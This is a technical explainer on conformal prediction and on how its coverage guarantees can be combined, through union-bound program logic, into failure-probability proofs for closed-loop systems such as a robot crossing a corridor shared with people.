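# Composing conformal prediction guarantees in closed-loop and sequential decision programs

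## Conformal prediction, closed loops and proofs about failure probability

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts error bounds on a predictive model's output. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the true answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 95%. The bound holds for any model, however poor, and for finite amounts of data, without knowledge of the data's distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) credits the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and the simplest version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

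Engineers now put these sets inside programs that act. For example, a robot's planner can steer around the whole region where a pedestrian might be, instead of around a single predicted position. Engineers would also like to prove that the whole program's probability of failure stays below a stated number. Proposals for AI systems with quantified safety guarantees depend on such proofs, which have to combine the error probabilities of many learned parts into one figure for the whole system. Conformal prediction looks like a natural source of error probabilities for the parts, but its one real assumption is exchangeability, which a program can easily break just by acting.

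### Split conformal prediction

The method starts from a trained model and n further examples, the calibration data, which played no part in the training and for which the true outcome is on record. The user picks α, the probability of error to tolerate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that comes down to this:

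1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how far the truth lies from the model's prediction. For a predicted quantity this can be the absolute error. For a classifier it can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
2. Compute the score of every calibration example and sort the n scores.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
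4. For a new input, return every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. This is the prediction set.

A miss is the event that the truth falls outside the set.

Here is the calculation with n = 19 and α = 0.05. Suppose a model predicts where a walking person will be one second from now, and the score is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position. Nineteen held-out examples give these (invented) scores, already sorted:

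0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.45, 0.62

Since (19+1) × (1−0.05) = 19, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, which is also the largest, at 0.62 m. For a new person, the prediction set is a disc of radius 0.62 m around the predicted position. If the user tolerates α = 0.10, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, and the radius shrinks to 0.45 m.

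The disc should contain the person 95% of the time if the nineteen calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable and no two scores tie. The new person's score, which nobody has seen yet, is then equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 20th when all twenty scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The disc misses the person only if the new score ranks 20th, above every calibration score, and the chance of that is 1 in 20.

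The same argument proves the general case. Without ties, the probability that the new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score is k/(n+1), and ties can only raise it. Setting k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ therefore gives a coverage of at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is rounded up. Without ties, the coverage also exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05, for example, the threshold is the 951st smallest score and the coverage is 951/1001, or about 95.005%.

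At the 5% level, a calibration set needs at least nineteen examples to give a finite threshold. With eighteen, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no 19th score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so the guarantee still holds but the prediction set contains every possible outcome and is useless. In general, a finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n+1), which becomes restrictive when a proof has to divide a small error allowance among many parts.

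The rank argument holds even for a bad model, which makes the prediction sets less precise but doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the prediction set is a random sample of the possible outcomes, just large enough to reach the promised coverage. Calibrating on the training data, however, can break the guarantee, because a model usually fits examples it has already seen better than new ones, which makes the calibration scores and the threshold too small.

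The 95% is also an average over both the new example and the draw of the nineteen calibration examples. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, which is one of several guarantees known as coverage.

A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two binary values: the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Knowing one value changes the probabilities for the other, but swapping the two does not change their joint distribution. In conformal prediction, exchangeability of the scores makes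 the new score equally likely to take any rank.

### A robot in a shared corridor

The running example is a warehouse robot that has to cross a corridor which people also use. Each crossing is a run of 50 control steps. At every step, a camera takes an image, a learned person detector reports where the people are, and a learned motion predictor forecasts where they will be shortly afterwards. The planner uses the forecasts to compute a speed and a direction. The robot then moves, the people move too, perhaps in response to the robot, and the camera takes the next image. The operator has 1,000 recorded runs with the true positions of the people, and must keep the probability that the robot touches anyone during a run at or below 0.05. No real warehouse would accept a limit that high, but it keeps the arithmetic readable.

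This cycle of observing, predicting, acting and observing the consequence is a closed loop. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) contrast it with open-loop control, in which a controller computes its entire sequence of actions before the system starts. Designers seldom rely on open-loop control alone when a system must handle noise and unexpected events, as it must in a corridor full of people.

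In a closed loop, the planner uses the conformal threshold as an extra safety margin. If the robot must stay at least b metres from everyone and the threshold for the predicted position is q metres, the planner keeps the robot at least b + q metres from each person's predicted position. The actual distance is then at least b metres as long as the person is within q metres of that position. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to summarise earlier work on planning among people who ignore the robot, and the rule is sound in that case.

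The steps within a single run are not exchangeable. Someone near the left wall at step 7 will still be near it at step 8, so swapping step 8 with step 40 produces a run in which people leap across the corridor and back, which has a very different probability from the original. The operator's 1,000 runs of 50 steps therefore do not amount to 50,000 exchangeable examples. Neighbouring steps would be dependent even if the robot only watched.

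The problem is worse when the robot acts on its predictions, because its earlier outputs affect its later inputs, and one miss can change the probability of another. Suppose the detector misses a person at step 12. The robot doesn't slow down, so at step 13 it is closer to that person than it would otherwise have been, perhaps at an angle where the detector is weak. The person jumps aside, a movement that rarely appears in the calibration data.

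Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write the dependence as a pair of equations. For a car and a pedestrian, with the time indices left out, they come down to this:

next x = F(x, u)

next y = G(y, ν, x, u)

The car's next state x depends on its present state and its control input u. The pedestrian's next state y depends on the pedestrian's present state and intentions ν, and also on x and u. If y did not depend on x and u, the earlier guarantee would apply. Because it does, the problem is circular. The car's plan depends on the size of the region around the pedestrian, which depends on the pedestrian's behaviour, which in turn depends on the car's plan. In the paper's example, the engineers start with a radius of 2 m, which they know to be safe under the first plan, and then observe that pedestrians stray less than that. These observations don't justify a smaller radius, because shrinking it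 would change the plan under which they were collected. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what people do when the car accelerates.

The shift also occurs when the new controller is more careful than the old one. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) consider a team that records calibration data with a controller that adds no margin for prediction error, computes the margin from those data, and then deploys a controller that respects it. The new controller would be safe with the desired probability if the other agents behaved as they did in the recordings, but they respond to its changed behaviour, so the recordings no longer represent how they act. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift because it comes from a change inside the system, not from an external change such as the weather or a new building. Recordings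 can also lack the robot altogether. The theory in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) allows a model of human behaviour that takes the robot's actions into account, but the implementation learned from pedestrian datasets with no robot actions in them.

If the controller and the conditions in the corridor stay fixed, whole runs are still exchangeable with one another, even though the steps within a run are not. The value of the operator's 1,000 runs therefore depends on which controller was driving when the cameras recorded them.

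### Adding up failure probabilities

The robot has two learned components and uses each of them 50 times. A guarantee for each single prediction does not by itself give a guarantee for the whole run. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026), a preprint on language-processing pipelines, calculates that three stages that each cover the truth 90% of the time will all cover it in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases, if their misses are independent. There is no reason to assume this independence in a closed loop.

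The standard tool for this situation is the union bound. For any events E₁, …, E_n,

Pr[E₁ or E₂ or … or E_n] ≤ Pr[E₁] + Pr[E₂] + … + Pr[E_n].

The bound holds because an outcome that belongs to several of the events counts once on the left and several times on the right. It doesn't require independence, so it holds even when one miss makes the next more likely, provided that each term on the right is a correct probability. For Kotte's three stages, it gives a failure probability of at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and so a joint coverage of at least 70%. This is only 2.9 percentage points below the 72.9% given by independence, an assumption that nobody could defend here.

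The union bound is looser when misses overlap. If all three stages miss on the same hard inputs, the true joint coverage may be close to 90%, but the bound still gives 70%. With many events, the bound can become uninformative. For example, fifty steps with a miss probability of 0.05 each give an upper bound of 2.5 on the probability of at least one miss, which rules nothing out because probabilities never exceed 1.

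Using such sums in a proof about a program requires a way to attach them to the program's text. A program logic is a set of rules for deriving statements about what a program does. In Hoare logic, the classical version, each statement consists of a precondition, a command and a postcondition. It means that if the precondition is true before the command runs, the postcondition is true afterwards. For example, if x is at least 0 before the command "add 1 to x" runs, it is at least 1 afterwards.

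Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, add a fourth part, a number β, for programs that involve chance. They write

⊢_β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

where Φ is the precondition, c the command and Ψ the postcondition. The judgement is valid if, from every starting state in which Φ is true, running c leads to a state in which Ψ is false with probability at most β. The number β is the failure index. Take a command that rolls a fair die and stores the result in x. The postcondition "x is at most 5" has failure index 1/6. Roll again, store the result in y, and the indices add: "x and y are both at most 5" has index 1/3. The exact probability of failure is 11/36, about 0.306, so the union bound gives away a little here too.

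Φ and Ψ are statements about one state of the program, and probability appears only in β. A prover can therefore reason about events with existing tools for deterministic programs and calculate failure probabilities separately. Barthe and colleagues also designed the logic to cover interactive programs, including those, like the robot's, in which later inputs depend on earlier outputs.

In this notation the operator's requirement reads:

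⊢_0.05 (50 control steps) : the robot stands at the entrance of the corridor ⟹ the robot has touched nobody

Part of the proof is deterministic. If every prediction set in the run contains the true value and the planner always keeps the required distance from those sets, there is no contact. The rest of the proof bounds the probability that at least one set in the run misses the true value.

That bound comes from a different source for the robot than for the programs that Barthe and colleagues verify. Their examples come from differential privacy, where a program adds random noise to its answers to protect the people in a database. The programmer chose the noise distribution, so the probability of a large error follows from a formula. The distribution of people in a corridor is unknown, so conformal prediction has to estimate a safe threshold from recordings. Its guarantee also has a different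 form from the one the logic requires. A valid judgement bounds the failure probability from every starting state that satisfies the precondition, whereas the 95% from the rank argument is an average over new inputs and calibration sets, and coverage may be much lower on mornings when the corridor is crowded.

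## Identify which coverage guarantee you have

The guarantees known as "coverage" differ in which random draws they average over, and a proof has to state which of them it uses.

D is the calibration data, (X, Y) is a new input and its true outcome, and C_D(X) is the prediction set. Each of the following must hold for every distribution the data might have.

- Marginal coverage: Pr over D and (X, Y) of [Y ∉ C_D(X)] ≤ α.
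- Calibration-conditional coverage: Pr over D of [ Pr over (X, Y) of [Y ∉ C_D(X)] ≤ α ] ≥ 1−δ.
- Coverage conditional on a group of inputs: for every group G on a list fixed in advance, Pr over D and (X, Y) of [Y ∉ C_D(X), given that X is in G] ≤ α.
- Coverage conditional on the exact input: for almost every x, Pr over D and Y of [Y ∉ C_D(x), given that X = x] ≤ α.

Long-run coverage is different in kind: it bounds the fraction of misses over many steps and attaches no probability to any single step.

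Calibration-conditional coverage is also called "training-conditional" or "sample-conditional" coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls it (ε, δ)-validity and arranges eight notions of validity in a cube, one for each choice of whether to condition on the training data, the input and the label. Papers on control often state their theorems in terms of marginal coverage. Lindemann and colleagues do so throughout their survey, and note that they could use calibration-conditional coverage everywhere instead.

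### The realised coverage of one calibration set

The operator calibrates once and then runs the robot for months on the same threshold. Suppose the calibration data are one score from each of several independent recorded runs, such as the motion predictor's error at step 10. The operator's concern during those months is realised coverage, the probability that a new prediction set contains the truth with the threshold fixed. Marginal coverage is the average of realised coverage over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

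For split conformal prediction with continuous scores, the whole distribution of the realised coverage is known, and its derivation is short:

1. Let F(s) be the probability that a fresh score is at or below s. If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, the realised coverage is F evaluated at that score.
2. Applying F to a continuous random score gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
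3. For that number to land near u, k−1 of the others must fall below u and n−k above it. Its density is therefore proportional to u^(k−1) × (1−u)^(n−k), which is the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 950 and the realised coverage follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution. Its mean is 0.95 and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so its standard deviation is about 0.007. Roughly 48% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty leads to a miss rate above about 6.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the same distribution is a worst case when scores can tie or when (n+1)(1−α) is not a whole number. Vovk traces the result to work on tolerance regions in the 1940s, before conformal prediction existed.

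The miss rate varies more across calibration sets, relative to α, when α is small. At α = 0.001 and n = 999, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and one calibration set in twenty gives a miss rate above 0.003, three times the nominal rate.

A coverage test has to match the guarantee it checks. To check marginal coverage, Lindemann and colleagues draw a fresh calibration set for every test point. In a simulated navigation task with a target of 95%, 500 repetitions gave 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, all within about 1.4 standard errors of the target. If an engineer instead calibrates once and tests on thousands of new inputs, the coverage they measure is one draw from the Beta distribution, so a result of 94% would not be a sign of a bug.

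Vovk's experiment used a public collection of 4,601 emails, with 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. At α = 0.05, the miss rate over eight random splits ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. The Beta law and the sampling noise of a 1,000-message test set together give the miss rate a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so 7.7% is fairly high. Vovk reports that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors.

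All of this requires independent draws from one distribution, whereas marginal coverage requires only exchangeability. For example, if we randomly draw nineteen people without replacement from a pool of twenty with different scores, and use the nineteen for calibration and the twentieth as the test case, the data are exchangeable and the marginal miss probability at α = 0.05 is exactly 1/20. But once the nineteen are known, so is the twentieth, and the realised coverage is either 1 or 0. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use calibration-conditional coverage in their planning loop but state the lemma under exchangeability, which is too weak. Their application is still valid because in each episode they collect independent runs under a fixed policy.

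### Paying for confidence

To get calibration-conditional coverage, the operator picks a small δ, the tolerated probability of drawing a bad calibration set, and raises the threshold until the realised miss rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. There are two standard ways to calculate the required threshold.

The simple way uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. Suppose the threshold came out so low that the realised miss rate is above α + γ. Then at least a share 1−α of the calibration scores must have fallen in a region whose true probability is at most 1−α−γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of that by e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives a recipe: run ordinary split conformal prediction at the stricter level

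α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) states the same bound in terms of the miss rate. At nominal level α, the realised miss rate exceeds α by more than the square-root term with probability at most δ.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.039. An operator who wants α = 0.05 has to calibrate at about 0.011, which moves the threshold from the 951st smallest score to the 990th. For any α below 0.039, the corrected level is negative and the recipe gives no usable threshold. Because the correction does not shrink with α, it is poorly suited to the small error allowances that long proofs require.

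*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance. The leading term of the allowance then scales with √(α(1−α)/n), so it shrinks as α does. For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.021. A related formula from Vovk, which Lindemann and colleagues recommend for small failure probabilities, gives 0.023.

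Neither is necessary, because the exact answer is easy to compute. The realised miss rate exceeds α only if at most n−k of the n calibration scores fall in the worst α share of the score distribution. The number that fall there is binomial, so the threshold can be the k-th smallest score for any k that satisfies

Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ n−k] ≤ δ.

For the same n, α and δ, this allows k = 962, so 38 calibration scores may lie above the threshold, compared with 49 for the marginal guarantee and 10 under Hoeffding's correction. Vovk proves both versions and shows that for continuous scores the binomial condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Any standard statistics package can evaluate the binomial condition, so there is little reason to use the Hoeffding form except when deriving a result by hand.

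The binomial condition also sets a minimum calibration set size. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score, k = n. It fails only if no calibration score falls in the worst α share, which happens with probability (1−α)^n, so n must be large enough that (1−α)^n ≤ δ.

| α | Examples for a finite marginal threshold | Examples for 95% confidence, binomial | Examples for 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
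|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The Hoeffding column gives the number at which the corrected level first rises above zero, and a finite threshold needs slightly more.

The bottom row applies to the operator. Dividing a total allowance of 0.05 equally over 50 steps leaves 0.001 per step. The 1,000 recorded runs are just enough for a finite marginal threshold at that level, but too few for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.001. Using the largest score as the threshold gives only 63% confidence.

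These results are for split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate outcome instead of setting calibration data aside, has the same marginal guarantee but need not have the calibration-conditional one. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which realised coverage is zero with probability close to α over draws of the data. They expect ordinary scores to behave better than this artificial one, but a proof cannot assume that they do.

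### Why nobody can promise coverage for the exact input

High confidence over the calibration draw does not guarantee coverage on mornings when the corridor is crowded, because the realised miss rate is an average over all inputs. If 10% of mornings are crowded and coverage is 68% on those and 98% on the rest, average coverage is 95%.

The ideal remedy would be a guarantee for the exact image in front of the camera. Vovk proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the distribution, and credits the idea to a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which goes as follows for the robot.

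Suppose a method guarantees coverage of 1−α at almost every input, for every distribution. Let x be any image that has probability zero of occurring exactly, as individual images do when inputs vary continuously, and let y be any position, however implausible. Now consider a slightly different distribution in which, with a tiny probability ε, the camera sees exactly x and the person stands at y, and otherwise everything is as before. Under this new distribution, x has a positive probability and the person is at y whenever x appears, so the method must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1−α.

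But n calibration examples from the altered world include an altered one with probability at most nε. If ε is small enough, the calibration data have almost the same distribution in both worlds. The set must therefore also include y in the original world with probability at least 1−α−nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y was arbitrary, the set for x contains any given position with probability at least 1−α. If the outcome is a real number, the set has infinite length with at least that probability.

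The conclusion applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth and easy ones, so a method with this guarantee cannot return narrow sets on well-behaved data and huge ones only on difficult data. It can do no better than a method that ignores the data and returns every possible outcome with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise.

You can get informative sets with exact conditional coverage if you assume more about the data. Vovk points to earlier work that does this by assuming a linear model with Gaussian noise. Otherwise, you can settle for approximate conditional coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists methods that improve input-conditional coverage in practice, such as changing the underlying model, reweighting the calibration examples or training scores that adapt to the input. These methods can make coverage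 more even, but they don't give you a number to use in a proof. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues for measuring how far a given method is from exact conditional coverage.

### Calibrating by group

The impossibility proof depends on inputs that never recur, but a group such as "crowded mornings" does, so the operator can calibrate on it. The operator sorts the calibration examples into groups, computes a separate threshold from each group's scores, and uses the threshold of its group for each new input. Examples within a group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies and gives a marginal guarantee for each group.

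Vovk's email experiment shows the size of the problem. With a single threshold at α = 0.05, the average miss rate was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Splitting the messages by an input feature instead, the share of dollar signs in the text, gave 6.70% for messages with few and 2.86% for messages with many. After separate calibration for legitimate email and spam, the averages were 5.10% and 5.15%. (Those groups depend on the true label, which is unknown at prediction time. The method handles this by testing each candidate label against that label's own threshold.)

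Calibrating each group separately requires more data. If 100 of the operator's 1,000 runs come from crowded mornings, the threshold for that group is the 96th smallest of 100 scores, and the realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, three times that of the full set. For 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 5%, the binomial condition requires the second-largest score as the threshold. At α = 0.001, every group needs its own 999 or 2,995 examples, depending on the guarantee. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 examples.

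The operator also has to define the groups before looking at the calibration scores. The guarantee holds only on average over each group, so coverage may still be poor under narrower conditions within a group, such as crowded mornings with low sun.

Separate thresholds work when each input belongs to only one group, but groups can overlap, as when a morning is both crowded and dark. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), by Barber and co-authors, handles overlap by taking the worst case over the groups of interest. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès later used a form of full conformal prediction to obtain exact coverage for every group on a list. Their method takes more computation, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration draws.

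Duchi's paper asks what the cheap method achieves for a calibration set already in hand. The method fits the threshold as a function of the input by quantile regression on the calibration scores, with one indicator variable per group. Duchi proves that, with high probability over the calibration draw, the miss rate exceeds α in none of d groups by more than a margin of order

√( α · d · log n / (n · Pr[G]) ),

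plus a smaller term, where Pr[G] is the probability of the group. The groups may overlap, and the result needs no assumption about the distribution beyond independent draws. Up to logarithmic factors, no method of this type can have a better rate.

The theorem is less helpful for calculating a figure because its margin contains an unspecified constant. A cruder version for groups that do not overlap has explicit constants. With two groups, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a group that makes up 10% of the inputs, its margin is about 6.6, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Separate calibration with the binomial condition gives a usable threshold from the same data. In Duchi's simulations, the regression method also covered too little without a correction, especially with fewer than about ten calibration examples per fitted parameter. The correction that worked best in those simulations is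 a heuristic.

### Many calls on one calibration set

A deployed program reuses the same threshold, so its misses are correlated. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the two-call case as an exercise. For independent inputs and distinct scores, the probability that both sets contain the truth is k(k+1)/((n+1)(n+2)). With n = 19 and α = 0.05, the chance of a miss on the first call is 1 in 20, but after one miss the chance of a second nearly doubles to 2 in 21, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold is too low. With n = 999, the chance of a second miss is 5.1%, so the effect almost disappears for two calls.

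Reusing one calibration set for 10,000 calls makes the total number of misses more variable. If each call had a fresh calibration set of 999 examples, the number of misses would average 500 with a standard deviation of 22. With one shared set, the average is still 500, but the standard deviation is 72, because a threshold that is too low or too high affects all 10,000 calls. Calibration-conditional coverage accounts for this by counting the failure probability δ once, at calibration, however many calls follow.

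The table compares the guarantees at α = δ = 0.05. The entries for 10,000 calls apply when the program's actions do not change the distribution of its inputs.

| Statement | What is random | What it needs | The next call | 10,000 calls on one calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Calibration data and new example | Exchangeable data; at least 19 examples | Misses with probability at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets | At most 500 misses expected, averaged over calibration sets; with n = 999, one set in twenty leads to about 620 or more |
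| Calibration-conditional | New example; the calibration draw enters only through the 95% confidence | Independent draws from one distribution; at least 59 examples | Misses with probability at most 5%, unless the calibration draw was one of the unlucky 5% | At most 500 misses expected, and at most 536 with probability 95% for independent calls, under the same single exception |
| Conditional on a group | Calibration data and new example from the group | Exchangeable data; groups fixed in advance; at least 19 examples per group | Misses with probability at most 5% in whichever group the input falls, averaged over calibration sets | Expected misses are at most 5% of the calls in each group, averaged over calibration sets |
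| Conditional on the exact input | Calibration data and the outcome for that input | A few recurring inputs, or assumptions about the distribution | Misses with probability at most 5% for this very input, averaged over calibration sets | Expected misses are at most 5% of the calls for each input, averaged over calibration sets |
| Long-run | Nothing has to be random | The true outcome after each call, to adjust the threshold | No bound | Close to 500 misses, but with a threshold that keeps moving instead of one calibration set |

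## State the guarantee in a form a program logic can use

Copying 95% marginal coverage directly into a proof in the union-bound logic gives a false theorem, sometimes a badly false one. Several other ways of using a conformal guarantee are sound, but their requirements on the data differ greatly. For fifty independent predictions and 1,000 calibration examples, one bounds the probability of at least one miss by 0.20, and another bounds it by 0.05 with the same threshold.

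### The rules of the union-bound logic

Barthe and colleagues call their logic aHL. A state is one assignment of values to all the program's variables, and a valid judgement has to bound the failure probability by β from every state that satisfies the precondition. A prover builds the judgement for a whole program out of judgements for its commands. Four rules do most of the work:

| Command | What the prover must show | Index of the result |
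|---|---|---|
| Draw a random value | From every state satisfying the precondition, the postcondition fails with probability at most β | β |
| c₁, then c₂ | c₁ establishes what c₂ requires, with index β₁, and c₂ establishes the goal, with index β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| If e then c₁ else c₂ | Both branches establish the same postcondition | The larger of the two indices |
| While e do c | Each pass preserves the invariant with index β, and there are at most k passes | k·β |

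Probability enters through the sampling rule. Barthe and colleagues add an axiom for each distribution that a program can draw from. For the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked distribution that privacy software uses to add noise, the axiom is that a draw x with mean e and parameter ε satisfies |x − e| ≤ (1/ε) log(1/β), except with probability β. This bound holds for any mean, so it holds from every state.

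The sequence rule shows why validity has to cover every state. Suppose c₁ establishes a condition Θ except with probability β₁, and c₂ leads from any state in Θ to the goal except with probability β₂. The program is in some random state m′ when c₁ ends. Either Θ is false there, which has probability at most β₁, or Θ is true and c₂ fails from m′ with probability at most β₂. The bound β₂ must hold at m′ itself, and an average over some other mix of states is not enough, because c₁ determines which states c₂ starts from.

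A prover may also weaken a postcondition or raise an index. Two judgements about the same command combine into one that has both postconditions and the sum of their indices. With index 0, the logic is ordinary Hoare logic. Barthe and colleagues also show how to translate any aHL proof into ordinary Hoare logic. An extra variable starts at 0, every random draw adds its failure probability to it, and the postcondition also states that the total is at most β. An engineer can therefore track the error budget in an existing verifier for deterministic programs.

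The logic can handle inputs that depend on earlier outputs, as Barthe and colleagues demonstrate on the Sparse Vector algorithm. For each of Q questions about a private database, the program reports whether the answer is roughly above a threshold, and the user may choose each question after seeing the earlier replies. The proof allots β/(Q+1) to the noise in the threshold and the same to the noise in each reply, for a total of β. The proof works because the program draws fresh Laplace noise every time, with the same distribution around the true answer whatever the user asked.

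### Why marginal coverage is not a valid premise

The tempting axiom for the robot's motion predictor is

⊢_0.05 observe y : true ⟹ y ∈ C_D(x)

where x is the camera image already in the state, D is the calibration data and y is the person's actual position. (The controller cannot read y, which exists only in the proof's model of the world.)

Suppose 90% of inputs arrive by day, with coverage 0.995, and 10% by night, with coverage 0.55. The average is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.9505, so marginal coverage holds at the 5% miscoverage level. If the program checks whether it is night and predicts only in that branch, the state before the prediction already records that it is night, but the axiom still assigns index 0.05 to a prediction that misses 45% of the time.

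If a program takes one input as it comes, the night branch produces a miss on only 4.5% of all inputs, because nights are rare. But a program can choose its inputs. A robot told to wait until night, when the corridor is emptier, makes all its useful predictions at night and misses on 45% of them.

The remedy is to treat the input and the outcome as a single random draw, with a precondition that concerns only the state before the draw. The program may branch on x afterwards, since the proof has already counted the possible miss. For the robot that waits for night, the proof then counts a possible miss for every input the robot looks at on the way. The robot looks at ten inputs on average, each with a miss probability of 0.0495, so the expected number of misses is 0.495, which covers the 45%.

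If the program has to branch before the draw, the operator can calibrate day and night separately and use the group guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. Only one branch runs, so the step's index is the larger of the two allowances, not their sum.

The wording of a specification can mislead in a similar way. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) presents a method that uses labelled data to fill in decision thresholds the programmer leaves blank. For a person detector, the programmer has to choose between two guarantees. One allows the detector to overlook a person in at most 5% of all images, and counts every empty image as a success. The other allows it to do so in at most 5% of the images that contain a person. If a tenth of the images contain a person, the first guarantee allows the detector to overlook half of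 the people.

The calibration data D cause a separate problem. After calibration, D is part of the state, so a valid judgement must hold for every D the precondition allows, including an unlucky one. In the pedestrian example, the threshold is the largest of nineteen scores. If the scores are continuous and independent, the chance that all nineteen fall in the lowest 80% of the distribution is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1 in 69. When that happens, the robot misses on more than 20% of new inputs.

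### Charge once for calibration and once for each draw

Calibration-conditional coverage fits the logic, because it separates the luck of the calibration draw from the luck of the next input. Consider this program, where P is the unknown distribution of the data:

- calibrate: draw D, which is n independent examples from P, and compute the threshold;
- T times: draw a fresh pair (x, y) from P, form the prediction set and act on it.

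Let Good(D) be the statement that a new pair from P falls outside its prediction set with probability at most α. For a given D this is simply true or false, so it can serve as a condition on states. Nobody can evaluate it, since P is unknown, but the proof never requires anyone to. The derivation has four steps:

1. ⊢_δ calibrate : true ⟹ Good(D). This is what calibration-conditional coverage asserts.
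2. ⊢_α draw (x, y) : Good(D) ⟹ Good(D) and y ∈ C_D(x). From any state in which Good(D) is true, a fresh pair misses with probability at most α, by the definition of Good. The draw leaves D alone, so Good(D) stays true.
3. The loop rule, with the invariant "Good(D) is true and every set so far contained the truth", gives index Tα for the T passes.
4. The sequence rule gives δ + Tα for the whole program.

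Bastani's synthesiser uses an earlier form of this argument. To count the people in a list of at most N images, it calibrates the detector so that each call errs with probability at most ε/N, with confidence 1 − δ/N. All the calls are then correct with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. Dividing δ by N is unnecessary when all calls share one threshold, because they all depend on a single calibration draw.

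Meeting this guarantee can take thousands of calibration examples. Assume for now that every step is a fresh draw, with T = 50 and a total allowance of 0.05. If δ = 0.01, each step may miss with probability 0.0008, which requires at least 5,755 calibration examples under the binomial condition. Dividing the allowance differently between δ and the steps barely lowers that number. With 1,000 examples, the best available bound is 0.20, obtained by using the largest score as the threshold, with α near 0.003 and δ near 0.05.

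Ordinary probability theory gives a much better bound for the same program. Averaged over the random draw of D, each of the 50 predictions misses with probability at most 1/1001 at the same threshold, so the union bound gives 50/1001, just under 0.05. The rules of aHL cannot reproduce this bound if calibration and prediction are separate commands, because D is part of the state once the calibration command has run, and the proof can no longer average over it.

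A proof can use the guarantee averaged over calibration sets if the program draws a new calibration set in the same command as each new pair. No randomness from calibration then remains in the state, so marginal coverage is a valid premise at each step, and the total failure bound over T steps is Tα, with no δ term. But fifty steps at α = 0.001 need fifty calibration sets of 999 examples each.

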